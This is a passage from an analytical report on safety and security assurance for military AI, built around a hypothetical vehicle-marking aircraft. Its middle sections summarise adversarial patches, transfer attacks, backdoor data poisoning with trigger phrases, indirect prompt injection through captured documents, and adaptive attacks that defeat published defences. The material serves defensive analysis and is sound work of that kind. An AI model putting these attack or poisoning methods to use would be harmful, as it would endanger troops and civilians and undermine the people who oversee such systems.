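The most direct remedy is to collect new images where the system will be used, but random filming finds rare targets slowly. If 1% of vehicles are military, a programme has to film about 30,000 vehicles to obtain 300 military ones. It can instead look for the cases its analysis has found to be missing from the data, such as loaded pick-ups or dusty ambulances. But Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, consider it almost impossible to capture every aspect of a battlefield in a data set, because terrain, population and the presence of civilians keep changing. Holland Michel argued in UNIDIR's *Known Unknowns* (2021) that developers can predict that unfamiliar data will cause failures without being able to predict each one.

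Simulation can supply images of vehicles that nobody has been able to film. In *Bridging a Gap in SAR-ATR* (2021), Inkawhich and colleagues trained networks only on simulated radar images of ten military vehicles and tested them on real ones. Differences between the simulated and real images caused serious errors at first, but a combination of training techniques raised accuracy to about 95%. Every test image showed one of the ten vehicles, so the test did not measure how often the networks would mistake a civilian lorry for one of them.

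Assaad and Dorsey doubt that simulation can fully reproduce a battle, and their doubt seems justified for places with many civilians. A tank's shape is easier to model than how people behave on market day in a town under bombardment. Simulated images are therefore more useful for training and finding failures than for proving a low error rate.

Retraining in theatre adapts a model to the place where it is used, and the overnight work on Ukraine shows that this can be fast. Striveworks (2026), a Texas company, says that its software delivered retrained models within hours during a demonstration at sea for the US Navy. Its press release gives no accuracy figures, so it is better evidence that the retraining was fast than that the models stayed accurate.

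Fast retraining also corrects only the errors that people find. In the new region, analysts who review the 476 marks will find all 396 wrong ones and can use them as training examples. They will not find the 20 military vehicles that the network missed, because those are among the 9,524 vehicles without a mark. They would need to check a random sample of roughly 1,300 unmarked vehicles to have a 95% chance of finding even one. A unit that skips this step may produce a network that makes fewer wrong marks but misses more launchers.

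The required improvement is also large. To make half of the marks right in the new region while still finding 80% of military vehicles, developers would have to cut the wrong-mark rate from 4% to about 0.8%. Lohn warns that training for one kind of unfamiliar data can reduce performance on another, so developers must repeat the old tests too. An enemy could also use images from the war zone to tamper with the next version of the network.

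### Detecting unfamiliar images

Software can also try to detect images that are unlike the training data. Some methods compare the image with the training set, while others use the network's confidence or internal calculations. Lohn considers these methods useful but insufficient, because people warned that an image is unfamiliar still do not know how the network will perform on it.

The same arithmetic applies to these warnings as to the marks. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images are unfamiliar, and the detector flags 80% of those and 5% of the others. It gives 80 justified warnings and 495 false ones, so only 14% of its warnings are right, and an operator may soon start to ignore them. In a region where most images are unfamiliar, the warnings would be much more reliable, but there would be so many that the network would be of little use. Knowing this would still help a commander decide whether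 to rely on the network.

There must also be a safe way to respond to the warnings. Lohn points out that a car without a steering wheel cannot hand control to a sleeping passenger, and that a military system without communications has a similar problem. If its data link works, the vehicle marker can stop showing marks and leave the operator to examine the plain video, provided that the operator still has the skill and time to do so.

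## Deliberate interference by an adversary

The error rates calculated for the vehicle-marking aircraft assume that nobody arranges the scene to mislead it. An enemy has good reasons to do this, because a rocket launcher that the aircraft fails to mark can keep firing, and a wrongly marked bus may lead to a strike that turns the population against whoever ordered it. Engineers need a different calculation for hazards that someone can cause on purpose, and evidence of what an enemy can do in practice.

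### Average risk and worst-case risk

A conventional risk estimate averages the loss over the conditions that engineers expect in use:

average risk = Σ P(c) × L(c)

Here c is a condition, such as a truck carrying pipes at dusk, P(c) is how often it occurs, and L(c) is the expected loss when it does. An enemy who can choose the condition will look for the most damaging one:

worst-case risk = max L(c), over every condition c that the enemy can produce

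The probability has dropped out of the formula, and the result now depends on which conditions are within the enemy's reach.

A roof pattern that hides a launcher but appears in only one random image in 100,000 raises the network's average miss rate of 5% by about 0.001 percentage points, an increase no official would delay a programme over. But if the enemy paints the pattern on all 100 of its launchers, the network will miss all 100 instead of about five.

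The pure worst case is too pessimistic to be much use, because an enemy can always park a launcher in a barn, where no network will find it. A more practical estimate includes q, the share of launchers that the enemy alters, and s, the share of altered launchers that the network misses:

miss rate = (1 − q) × ordinary miss rate + q × s

If the network misses 5% of unaltered launchers and 80% of altered ones, and the enemy alters half of its launchers, the overall miss rate is 42.5%. Testers can estimate the miss rate on altered launchers by attacking the system themselves, but intelligence analysts have to judge what share of launchers the enemy will alter. Testing on more pictures of unaltered launchers improves only the estimate of the 5% rate.

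Both q and s can change within weeks. Daniel Patt, a defence analyst at the Hudson Institute, told Congress in 2024 that the satellite-guided Excalibur artillery shell hit its targets 70% of the time when Ukraine first used it, but only 6% of the time six weeks later, after Russian forces had adapted their jamming.

### What an enemy can change

| Type of interference | What the enemy changes | Example for the vehicle marker | What the enemy needs |
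|---|---|---|---|
| Camouflage and decoys | How an object looks to people as well as machines | Netting over a launcher, or a wooden launcher in a field | Materials and time |
| Evasion attack | What the model observes, in a way that exploits its particular errors | A printed pattern on a launcher's roof | Knowledge of the network or a similar one |
| Data poisoning | The training data | Images that teach the network to ignore lorries with a certain symbol | A way to get images into the training set |
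| Compromised supplier | Software, hardware or a model before delivery | A purchased network with hidden behaviour | Influence over a vendor |
| Sensor jamming and deception | The signals that reach a sensor | A dazzled camera, or false navigation signals that put the aircraft over the wrong street | Suitable equipment within range |
| Hidden instructions | Text that a language model reads | A sentence in a captured document telling a model to leave a site out of its summary | A way to put text in front of the model |

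Khlaaf's template for an operational design domain has a category, "vector", for the routes an attacker could use. These include sensors, training and input data, the model's parameters, software infrastructure and user interfaces, among others. A programme that fills in this category has to consider an attacker before it chooses any safety measures.

Disguising a launcher can endanger civilians as well as troops. After operators learn that the enemy hides launchers under the covers of delivery lorries, they may approve attacks on lorries that they would previously have rejected.

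### Printed patterns on cars

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, studied printed patterns that stop a neural network from finding cars in overhead images. They trained a version of YOLOv3, a widely used detector from 2018, on such images. They assumed the attacker knew everything about the network, and they used software to find printable patterns that lowered its confidence that a car was present.

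They first added the patterns to stored pictures by computer. The scores below are mean average precision, which penalises both missed cars and false detections, and a perfect detector would score 100%:

| Pattern | On the roof | In strips around the car |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 56% |
| Random | 20% | 27% |
| Optimised against the network | 6% | 7% |

Woo and Lee attribute the losses mainly to the optimised patterns rather than to simply having something on or near the car. Their confidence measurements support this, since the optimised roof pattern reduced the network's confidence by 73% and the random one by only 29%. But the detection scores suggest otherwise, because a random roof pattern caused about 70% of the total loss. An enemy with no knowledge of this network could have done much of the damage with any unusual covering.

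The two measures also give different results for simulated weather. Woo and Lee conclude that simulating rain, fog and snow while developing a pattern does not make it more effective, and by the confidence measure it usually did not. But in all six comparisons, patterns developed with simulated weather reduced the detection score more than patterns developed without it. Programmes should therefore judge an attack by the errors that matter to them, such as missed launchers, and not by confidence alone.

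The physical tests used sheets of coated paper on and around three cars. Cameras filmed the cars from about 40 metres up in a side street and from a drone about 60 metres above a car park. In the street, a sheet of roughly 1.2 by 0.8 metres on the roof cut the network's average confidence to between 20% and 34% of its normal level. In the car park, confidence fell to between 21% and 75%. Strips around the car had reduced confidence most in the computer tests, but in the street they only cut it to 43% and 75%. Woo and Lee suggest that small changes in position and viewing angle spoil the effect of the strips, while a sheet on the roof moves with the car. A programme that tested only edited pictures would therefore have prepared for the strips rather than the roof sheet.

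A fall in the network's confidence hides a car only if the confidence drops below the level needed for the display to mark it. Suppose the normal confidence is 0.95 and the display shows a mark above 0.5. The mark disappears if confidence falls to 34% of normal, which is 0.32, but stays if it falls to 75% of normal, which is 0.71.

These results come from one old detector and a few cars, filmed from much closer than many military aircraft would fly. The table of physical results cites a 2022 study by Du and colleagues, so the measurements may be older than the paper. The results are good evidence that printed patterns can work outdoors, but they do not give a miss rate for a current military system.

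### Attacks prepared on a different model

An enemy will rarely have a complete copy of the network, unless an aircraft crashes and its computer survives. Keeping the network secret gives only limited protection, because an attack developed on one model often works on another. Similar networks make some of the same errors, which makes a second ambulance detector less useful and also helps an enemy who has only a similar network to practise on.

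In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2017), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues trained their own substitute models and altered pictures of handwritten digits to fool them. Models hosted by Amazon and Google then misclassified 96% and 89% of the altered pictures. In *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025), Li, Zhao and colleagues used freely available models to alter ordinary images, and report success rates above 90% against the commercial models GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1, which OpenAI has since replaced. In both studies the researchers submitted image files directly, so the alterations did not have to work after printing, at a distance or in changing light.

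Physical attacks carry over less reliably. *APRICOT* (Braunegg and colleagues, 2020) presents more than 1,000 photographs of printed patterns in public places. The patterns were hard to keep effective in uncontrolled settings, but some still caused the intended false detections in the models they were made for, and sometimes in other models.

Secrecy therefore makes an attack harder but doesn't rule it out. A programme could measure how much secrecy helps by having one team attack the vehicle marker with full knowledge of it and another attack it using only public models. If the first team hides 80% of launchers and the second hides 20%, secrecy is valuable, but the programme has to plan for an adversary learning how the marker works.

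### Poisoned data and compromised suppliers

An enemy who tampers with training data can create a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how many poisoned documents it takes to create a backdoor in a language model. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

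With 250 documents, the backdoor worked in models of every size, even though the largest were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It did not work with 100 documents. Researchers previously assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. For the largest model, 0.1% would be about 155,000 documents of the length used in the study. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of its training text.

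So few poisoned documents are very hard to find by inspection. If the largest model's training text consisted of 100 million documents, reviewers would have to read about 1.2 million chosen at random to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one poisoned document. Ordinary performance tests are unlikely to help either, because the models wrote normally when the trigger was absent.

Souly and colleagues also tested the attack on finished models that they trained further. They taught Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, to obey harmful requests that came with a trigger and refuse them otherwise. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, not on their share of the data.

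The study undermines the argument that a training set is safe because it is enormous, but it does not show that 250 pictures would be enough to poison a vehicle detector. Gibberish is also a simple behaviour to teach, and the leading commercial models probably have far more than 13 billion parameters. In a related experiment, in which the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor.

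Image networks can acquire backdoors. In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg built a traffic-sign classifier that misread stop signs as speed-limit signs when they carried a particular sticker. After the researchers retrained the network for another task, the trigger still reduced its accuracy by an average of 25%. A programme that buys a pre-trained network and adapts it to military vehicles could inherit a similar weakness.

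Khlaaf and Myers West consider commercial models especially exposed because armed forces use versions that are not separate from those sold to the public, so a flaw introduced in the supply chain could reach both. They also cite a warning by Jane Rathbun, the US Navy's chief information officer, that commercial models have "inherent security vulnerabilities" and are "not recommended for operational use cases".

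Retraining in a war zone gives an enemy another way to interfere, because it can stage scenes for the aircraft's camera if it knows the images will be used to train the next version of the network. For example, it could repeatedly use military lorries for what looks like civilian work. If analysts label those lorries as civilian, the enemy has poisoned the training data without breaking into a computer. Overnight retraining, which helped American staff adapt Maven to Ukraine, would leave little time to notice the deception. A unit could reduce this risk by limiting how many images from any one street or day go into an update, although that would slow its response to real changes.

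### Instructions hidden in text

Language models that summarise intelligence receive both their instructions and their source material as text, and they do not reliably keep the two apart. An enemy can exploit this by placing an instruction in a document that the model will read, a technique known as indirect prompt injection. For example, if a model sorts captured messages for targeting staff, one message might contain an instruction to describe a weapons store as a clinic, or a clinic as a weapons store.

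*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against such instructions and against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's restrictions. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers adapted their attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The tests did not use military systems, but they show that a defence's score can be very misleading if testers do not adapt their attacks to it.

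It is safer to assume that anyone who can write text the model reads can influence its output. Analysts applying STPA to the targeting process would then treat each captured document as a possible source of commands, and examine whether a person checks the original before acting on the model's summary.

### Whether such attacks work on a battlefield

In 2022, RAND, a research organisation that often works for the Pentagon, published *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, in which Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues examined attacks meant to hide objects from military AI. They concluded that many were infeasible to design and deploy because they required too much knowledge and depended on impractical ways of reaching the system. The attacks they describe involve analysing a neural network's parameters, which an enemy would first have to obtain. Zhang and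 colleagues also thought that long-established methods of concealment could work as well or better at lower cost.

Simple deception works. In 2022, The Washington Post reported that wooden copies of American rocket launchers in Ukraine had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre describes a test in which a camera system trained to detect people walking failed to detect any of the eight US Marines who tried to approach it. Two somersaulted across the field, two hid under a cardboard box, and one moved disguised as a small tree.

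These cases, like Woo and Lee's results with random patterns, support RAND's view that an enemy seldom needs advanced mathematics. That is little comfort about safety, because a launcher hidden under a tarpaulin is as dangerous to nearby troops as one hidden by an optimised pattern. RAND's study also covered only hidden objects, not false marks, which are the main danger to civilians.

Attacking the computers around a model may be even easier. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) reports that mathematical attacks from academic research may fail in the real world, and that cyberattacks on the AI part of a system are often more practical for an enemy who already has access to the network. For example, an intruder who can replace the file containing the vehicle marker's parameters does not need a roof pattern to interfere with it.

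The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, has run two programmes on these problems. GARD, short for Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception, began in 2020 and concentrated on defences. Its participants released a toolbox of methods, the APRICOT photographs, and Armory, a platform for running attacks and defences under the same conditions. Shared tests make it harder for developers to claim success against an attack they chose themselves.

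DARPA's SABER programme is building a red team to test how well attacks on military AI systems work in the field. DARPA acknowledges that researchers have mostly demonstrated such attacks in laboratories, with complete control of the data and access to the model, so their findings may not apply to military operations. According to AFCEA, a defence communications association, the programme begins with a four-month planning stage. A nine-month stage with four exercises follows, in which teams set baselines for attackers and defenders and test attacks on uncrewed ground vehicles.

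SABER's scope suits the vehicle marker well. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) confirms that the program focuses on discriminative AI, which sorts or detects things, and not on language models. Tampering with the software that runs a model also counts as a valid attack, which fits the view that cyberattacks may be the easier route. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported in March that Lockheed Martin and BAE were taking part and that the work covers ground and air systems that could enter service within one to three years. SABER does not appear to have published success rates, so RAND's doubts about feasibility remain largely untested in public.

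### How much disturbance the defences cover

In adversarial training, developers attack the network while it learns and train it to give the right answer anyway. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the best published results. Attacks stronger than those used to test such a network can still beat it.

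Certified defences guarantee that no change to the input below a stated size will alter the answer. De Palma and colleagues trained networks so that this guarantee is easier to prove. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues instead added random noise to many copies of a picture, removed it with a second network and took a vote among the resulting answers. *PatchCleanser*, by Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), covers different parts of the picture in turn, so that at least one version hides the attacker's pattern.

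| Defence | Change covered | Correct on unaltered pictures | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson and colleagues | Every colour value by up to 3% of its range, in very small pictures | 94% | 74% (measured) |
| De Palma and colleagues | The same | 53% | 35% (guaranteed) |
| Carlini and colleagues | A total change of 0.5, explained below | 83% | 71% (guaranteed with high confidence) |
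| PatchCleanser | Any change within one square covering 2% of the picture | 84% | 62% (guaranteed) |

The percentages are not directly comparable, because the first two defences were tested on sorting tiny pictures into ten classes and the others on sorting larger ones into 1,000. None of these tests involved finding vehicles in a street.

The second column matters more than the third, because a printed sheet makes a much larger change than most of these defences cover. Carlini and colleagues measure the total change as the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with each colour value running from 0 to 1. If a sheet on a roof covers 500 pixels and changes all three colour values in each by half their range, the total is √(1,500 × 0.5²), or about 19, which is nearly 40 times the limit of 0.5. The sheet also changes each value by 50%, far more than the 3% limit in the first two rows.

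PatchCleanser is a better match because its guarantee holds for any change inside the square. The sheet in Woo and Lee's tests covers one square metre, about 12% of the area of an ordinary car seen from above, so it takes up less than 2% of the picture only if the car fills less than about a sixth of the picture. Several separate sheets, or paint over the whole vehicle, would fall outside the guarantee. An enemy does not have to stay within the limit that a proof depends on, so a certificate is useful only if engineers can explain why larger changes are unlikely or easy to notice.

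Defences also need testing by people who know how they work. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented all 13 published defences they examined by adapting their attacks to each one. A programme should ask who attacked its defence, how long they had and whether they knew its design.

Data provenance, a record of where each image came from and who handled it, is the main protection against poisoning. Developers can store a digital fingerprint of each image when they collect it and reject any file that no longer matches. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues calculated that an attacker could have poisoned 0.01% of two large public image collections for $60, because the collections were lists of web addresses whose contents could change. In the smaller collection, 0.01%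 is about 40,000 pictures. Fingerprints would reveal such changes, but not a staged scene or a dishonest label that was there from the start. Provenance also has no accuracy score, so a programme can only report how much of its data has a complete record.

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) argues for managing these attacks through the design of the larger system and its processes, which may be a better use of resources than strengthening the network. For the vehicle marker, this approach could mean comparing the network's marks with the radar that tracks incoming rockets to their launch point. A roof pattern that causes errors in the camera-based marks would not affect the radar.

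### Adding an attacker to the hazard analysis

In *Security-Informed Safety: If It's Not Secure, It's Not Safe* (2013), Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud argue for joining safety and security work. Khlaaf recommends the same approach for AI, making security analysis part of the wider safety assessment and using its findings to identify further harms.

Analysts start with a hazard they have already identified, such as an attack on a civilian vehicle, and ask how someone could cause it deliberately. They then check every assumption that depended on chance. A fault tree might show that the data link loses an abort order once in 100 attempts, and that civilians approach a target after approval once in 100 attacks. If the two events are independent, they coincide once in 10,000 attacks. But an enemy who jams the link whenever civilians approach can block the abort order almost every time they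 do, so the events are no longer independent and their probabilities can't simply be multiplied.

The probability rating needs to change as well. Khlaaf warns against borrowing the scores that security teams use to rank software vulnerabilities, because those scores are subjective and do not describe threats to the design as a whole. A better basis for the rating would be the materials, knowledge of the network, access and time that the enemy would need. Covering a roof requires a sheet and a few minutes, while changing the stored parameters requires access to a protected computer. Analysts can rate the first as highly likely even if nobody has done it yet, and revise the rating when the enemy captures an aircraft or the programme adopts a public model.

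STPA-Sec extends STPA to include attackers in the analysis of unsafe commands. William Young, a US Air Force officer, and Nancy Leveson described it in *An Integrated Approach to Safety and Security Based on Systems Theory* (2014). As in STPA, analysts begin with the losses and the unsafe commands, but they consider deliberate causes as well as accidental ones when they write the loss scenarios. Young and Leveson argue that security work too often begins with a list of threats, which is never complete.

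The unsafe command "the network does not mark a rocket launcher that is about to fire on troops" can have accidental causes, such as dust or a shortage of training images, or deliberate ones, such as a roof pattern, a poisoned training set or a blinded camera. In each case, the operator sees an unmarked street and concludes that it is safe. Analysts can therefore require that an unmarked street never counts as evidence that no launcher is present. That constraint helps against attacks nobody has predicted, but following it takes time because someone still has to search the street by other means.

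A useful analysis also needs people who think like the enemy. Khlaaf distinguishes two uses of the word "red-teaming". In security, it means staging a realistic attack to see whether an organisation detects and responds to it. The word is also used more loosely for trying prompts that make a language model produce harmful text. For the aircraft, a realistic exercise would include the operator, the commander and the unit that maintains the network. Testers could place altered vehicles in a training area and record how many the unit misses and how long it takes to suspect deception.

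### Rules written for electronic intrusion

Most security rules were written with intruders in mind, but an adversary can attack an AI system without breaking into it. Harvard's Belfer Center pointed out in 2019 that AI makes physical objects a means of cyberattack, since a few pieces of tape on a stop sign could make a self-driving car misread it as a green light. An enemy could similarly put a sheet on the roof of its own launcher to mislead an AI system, and it is doubtful whether existing rules cover this.

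In civil aviation, DO-326A (2014) sets out a security process alongside the safety assessment. Engineers identify how an attack could affect the aircraft's safety and provide stronger protection where the effects would be worse. But the standard covers only "intentional unauthorized electronic interaction", which includes malware and forged data but excludes physical attacks and electromagnetic jamming. A roof pattern probably falls outside this definition, because the enemy uses no electronic connection and changes only an object it owns, though one could argue that the pattern forges the data entering the camera.

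American medical law has a similar emphasis. Since 2023, manufacturers of devices that can connect to the internet have had to give the FDA a plan for dealing with vulnerabilities and a list of the device's software components. The FDA's draft guidance on AI devices also names data poisoning and model evasion among the threats to consider. However, hospitals mostly face these threats through their computers. For *CT-GAN* (2019), Mirsky and colleagues added and removed signs of lung cancer in scans and deceived three radiologists nearly every time, but an attacker would first need access to the scans. Encryption can prevent that access, but it can't stop an adversary from painting a lorry to deceive a military system.

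The Department of Defense's *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) comes closest to recognising the problem. It lists 23 threats to AI systems in use, including evasion attacks, floods of misleading data and "physical environment access". The Pentagon took these threats from ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI maintained by the research organisation MITRE. But the guide recommends the same general measures for all 23: configuration control, identification requirements, cryptographic protection, contingency planning, scanning and monitoring.

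These measures work well against some of the threats:

| Interference | Does the enemy enter a computer or data link? | How well the Pentagon's measures fit |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the network's stored parameters | Yes | Well: access controls and integrity checks |
| Sending false video to the operator | Yes | Well: encryption and authentication |
| Poisoning images through a contractor | Not necessarily, since the contractor may have legitimate access | Partly: supplier reviews and provenance records |
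| Jamming the data link | No | Partly: contingency plans, but not prevention |
| Staging scenes for the next retraining | No | Poorly: the images are genuine and unaltered |
| Putting a pattern on a launcher's roof | No | Poorly: every computer and message is intact |

The guide's detailed list of controls includes some more promising measures. It includes checks on a system's inputs, although a video showing a roof pattern would still be a valid file. It also includes threat modelling and penetration testing during development, and the Pentagon calls for tests in a realistic contested environment to confirm that supply-chain threats are under control. A programme could use such tests to measure its miss rate on altered vehicles, but the guide does not require that measurement or set a limit on the miss rate.

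Responsibility for the result is also unclear. The guide leaves expectations about an AI system's performance to a separate toolkit, and the officials who authorise the system's cybersecurity are not responsible for its performance. A security team can therefore treat a missed launcher as a problem for the performance testers, who can treat a painted roof as a problem for the security team. The guide is also advisory, and each part of the department may adapt it.

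In 2022, a workshop organised by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and Stanford discussed how far standard cybersecurity processes could handle weaknesses in AI (CSET, 2023). The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) advises the Air Force to supplement its usual cybersecurity tests with attacks on the AI component itself. It also treats strong cyber defence as the first protection against many, and probably most, adversarial attacks. Both kinds of testing are necessary, because an aircraft with perfect encryption can still fail to detect launchers that an adversary has painted to disguise them.

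A programme could list "the enemy changes what the camera sees" as a separate hazard in its MIL-STD-882E tracking log and assign it to a named engineer, which would settle who is responsible. The entry would record the miss and wrong-mark rates from the latest red-team exercise, the materials and knowledge the testers used, and the date. The unit would have to repeat the exercise after a few weeks in contact with an enemy that adapts.

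## Monitors, backups and human approval around the model

Nobody can prove that the vehicle marker's network will recognise the next pick-up truck, but engineers can treat the network's output as a proposal and add simpler parts that block dangerous proposals. This works well when a computer can measure the danger, such as an aircraft flying too low. No instrument measures whether a vehicle is military, so the main safeguard against a wrong mark is often a person, and people are less reliable in that role than many designs assume.

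### Run-time assurance step by step

In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in an F-16 during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while an instructor in another aircraft shouted over the radio. An automatic system then detected that the jet was about to hit the ground, rolled its wings level and pulled up. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, use this rescue to introduce run-time assurance. The unverified controller in that jet was a person, but the same arrangement can supervise a neural network:

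1. The primary controller, which nobody has fully verified, proposes a command.
2. A monitor reads the aircraft's speed, height and position and predicts where the command would lead.
3. If the aircraft could still recover afterwards, the command goes through unchanged.
4. If not, a verified backup replaces or alters the command.
5. The primary controller gets control back, either as soon as the aircraft is safe or after some further condition.

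The monitor has to act before the aircraft reaches a limit. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles an hour. It has not hit the wall, but no brakes can save it. With speed v, distance d and maximum braking a, the car is safe only if:

v² ≤ 2ad

An aircraft cannot stop in the air, so its backup may be a level turn. If it flies straight at a boundary, it needs a distance of at least:

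R = v² / (g × tan φ)

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity and φ is the angle of bank. At 50 metres a second and 30 degrees of bank, the vehicle-marking aircraft needs about 440 metres, plus the distance it covers while rolling into the turn. At twice the speed it needs four times as much. The formula does not depend on how the network chose its course, so engineers can replace the network without verifying the monitor again.

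The guarantee depends on how accurate the aircraft model is. Miller, Zeitler and colleagues add in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) that existing designs tend to intervene too readily and can in principle still allow safety violations.

Abrupt takeovers can also spoil a manoeuvre that needed only a small correction. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a system that blends the two commands instead:

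command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command, with λ = e^(−βh)

Here h is the margin left before the limit, and β determines how sharply the backup takes over. If h is measured in seconds and β is 0.5, the backup has less than 1% of the control ten seconds from the limit, 37% at two seconds and all of it at the limit.

In September 2024 a pilot tried to break limits on g-force, altitude and position in a modified F-16 fitted with this system. The researchers report that the system succeeded in all 14 tests, although the g-force briefly exceeded its limit by a fraction of a g. Such an overshoot could not happen in their simplified model, but the real aircraft responded with a slight delay. Setting limits slightly inside the point of danger would be prudent.

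Run-time assurance could also help with certification. Fenn and colleagues explain that aviation practice might allow the AI to be developed to Level C if the monitor and backup meet Level A, which would bring the AI within the range of the draft machine learning standard. But the monitor would have to detect every dangerous failure of the AI under all operating conditions, and they doubt that this is feasible.

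### The X-62A

The jet in those tests was the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to try out experimental flight controls. AI agents began flying it in late 2022, and in September 2023 they flew it in mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot.

The aircraft's safety system dates from the 1990s and monitors more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current. When the aircraft approaches one of these limits, a "safety trip" disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot on board. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, called the AI agents "completely unproven robots" but rated every test flight as low risk, meaning no riskier than normal flying in an F-16.

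*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) describes a planned flight test of a neural network. Under the plan, trips confine experiments to part of the aircraft's full range of flight, so a safety pilot has room to recover if a test goes wrong. The plan also required engineers to try every scenario in simulation first.

This protection let engineers change the AI quickly. Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the team made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 flights. The Air Force Research Laboratory reports that engineers could switch algorithms on the aircraft in minutes. Rapid changes were useful because the agents did not behave exactly as they had in simulation, as DARPA's programme manager acknowledged in *ACE Program’s AI Agents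 Transition from Simulation to Live Flight*, a release carried by I-Connect007.

In the dogfights the two jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour, and the safety pilots never had to use their switch. Kohler does not report how often the automatic trips intervened. Even 21 flights without an intervention would show only that the intervention rate was below about 14% per flight, by the 3/n rule for clean trials. Officials declined to say how often the AI won. DARPA's programme manager told Defense News (2024) that the purpose was to show that such agents could be tested safely. The flights are good evidence of that, but they do not establish that the AI would be safe without the limits and the pilots.

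They also left out much of what makes combat difficult. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the X-62A had not used real-world sensors or faced contested environments or uncooperative adversaries. The sensor gap has since narrowed. In April 2026, AI agents used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept airborne targets (Kohler, *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*), completing 27 intercepts in eight flights (D'Urso, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*, 2026). Following an aircraft that testers have supplied as a target is still much easier than deciding whether an unknown vehicle is civilian.

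Parallel tests that month tried improved rules for keeping autonomous aircraft within limits the user sets. A newer programme, VENOM, also keeps a pilot in the cockpit. Its modified F-16s began flying in June 2026, and about a month later an AI agent took control while pilots monitored it, according to Stassis's *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s* (2026). The Aviationist's *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification* (2026) explains that the pilot can change between human and AI control with a switch, and that the jet's core software is unchanged.

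The Air Force also plans to buy more than 1,000 uncrewed combat aircraft, which will have no pilot on board to take over. A remote pilot may lose the data link at the moment of a safety trip, and the automatic backup would then have to recover the aircraft alone. The record of the X-62A's safety pilots is therefore weak evidence that those aircraft will be safe.

### What a monitor can check about a target

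A flight monitor compares an instrument reading with a limit. To check the network's mark on a vehicle in the same way, a monitor would need a separate measurement of whether the vehicle is military, and any device that provided one would have to solve the same problem as the network. Fenn and colleagues describe this as circular because engineers need trustworthy perception to check perception.

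A simple monitor can still check other facts about an attack, such as whether the aircraft is inside the authorised area, whether the approval has expired, and whether the target's coordinates match a no-strike list of hospitals, schools and other protected places.

An automatic check of target coordinates against the no-strike list might have prevented the American attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which killed 42 people in October 2015. According to the US military's investigation, the hospital was on the list, but the gunship's crew had taken off in a hurry without loading it. About a minute before firing, the crew sent the coordinates to a headquarters that had the list, and nobody noticed the match. A few lines of ordinary code could do this check in far less than a minute, and engineers could test that code thoroughly.

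Such a list protects only the places that somebody has entered. It would not have protected the school in Minab if the staff compiling it had used the same outdated information that was in the target database. It also does not cover vehicles such as a bus or a farmer's pick-up. The 20 wrong marks on each pass over the town may all lie inside the authorised area and far from any protected building. An enemy can also falsify satellite navigation signals, so the monitor should compare the satellite position with one from another source.

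Many detectors of unfamiliar images are also machine-learned, as Fenn and colleagues point out. These detectors seem to offer a more general check, but they need much the same assurance as the network they monitor. It is easier to verify a separate instrument that measures conditions known to cause errors. If tests show that the network fails in poor light, the monitor can use a light meter's readings to determine when to hide the marks. This does not help with undiscovered causes of error.

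The monitor could also count the marks, although the count cannot show which ones are wrong. In the town, the network should mark about 39 of every 1,000 vehicles. If it marks 150, either many more military vehicles have arrived or the network is making far more mistakes, and the unit should find out which before attacking anything.

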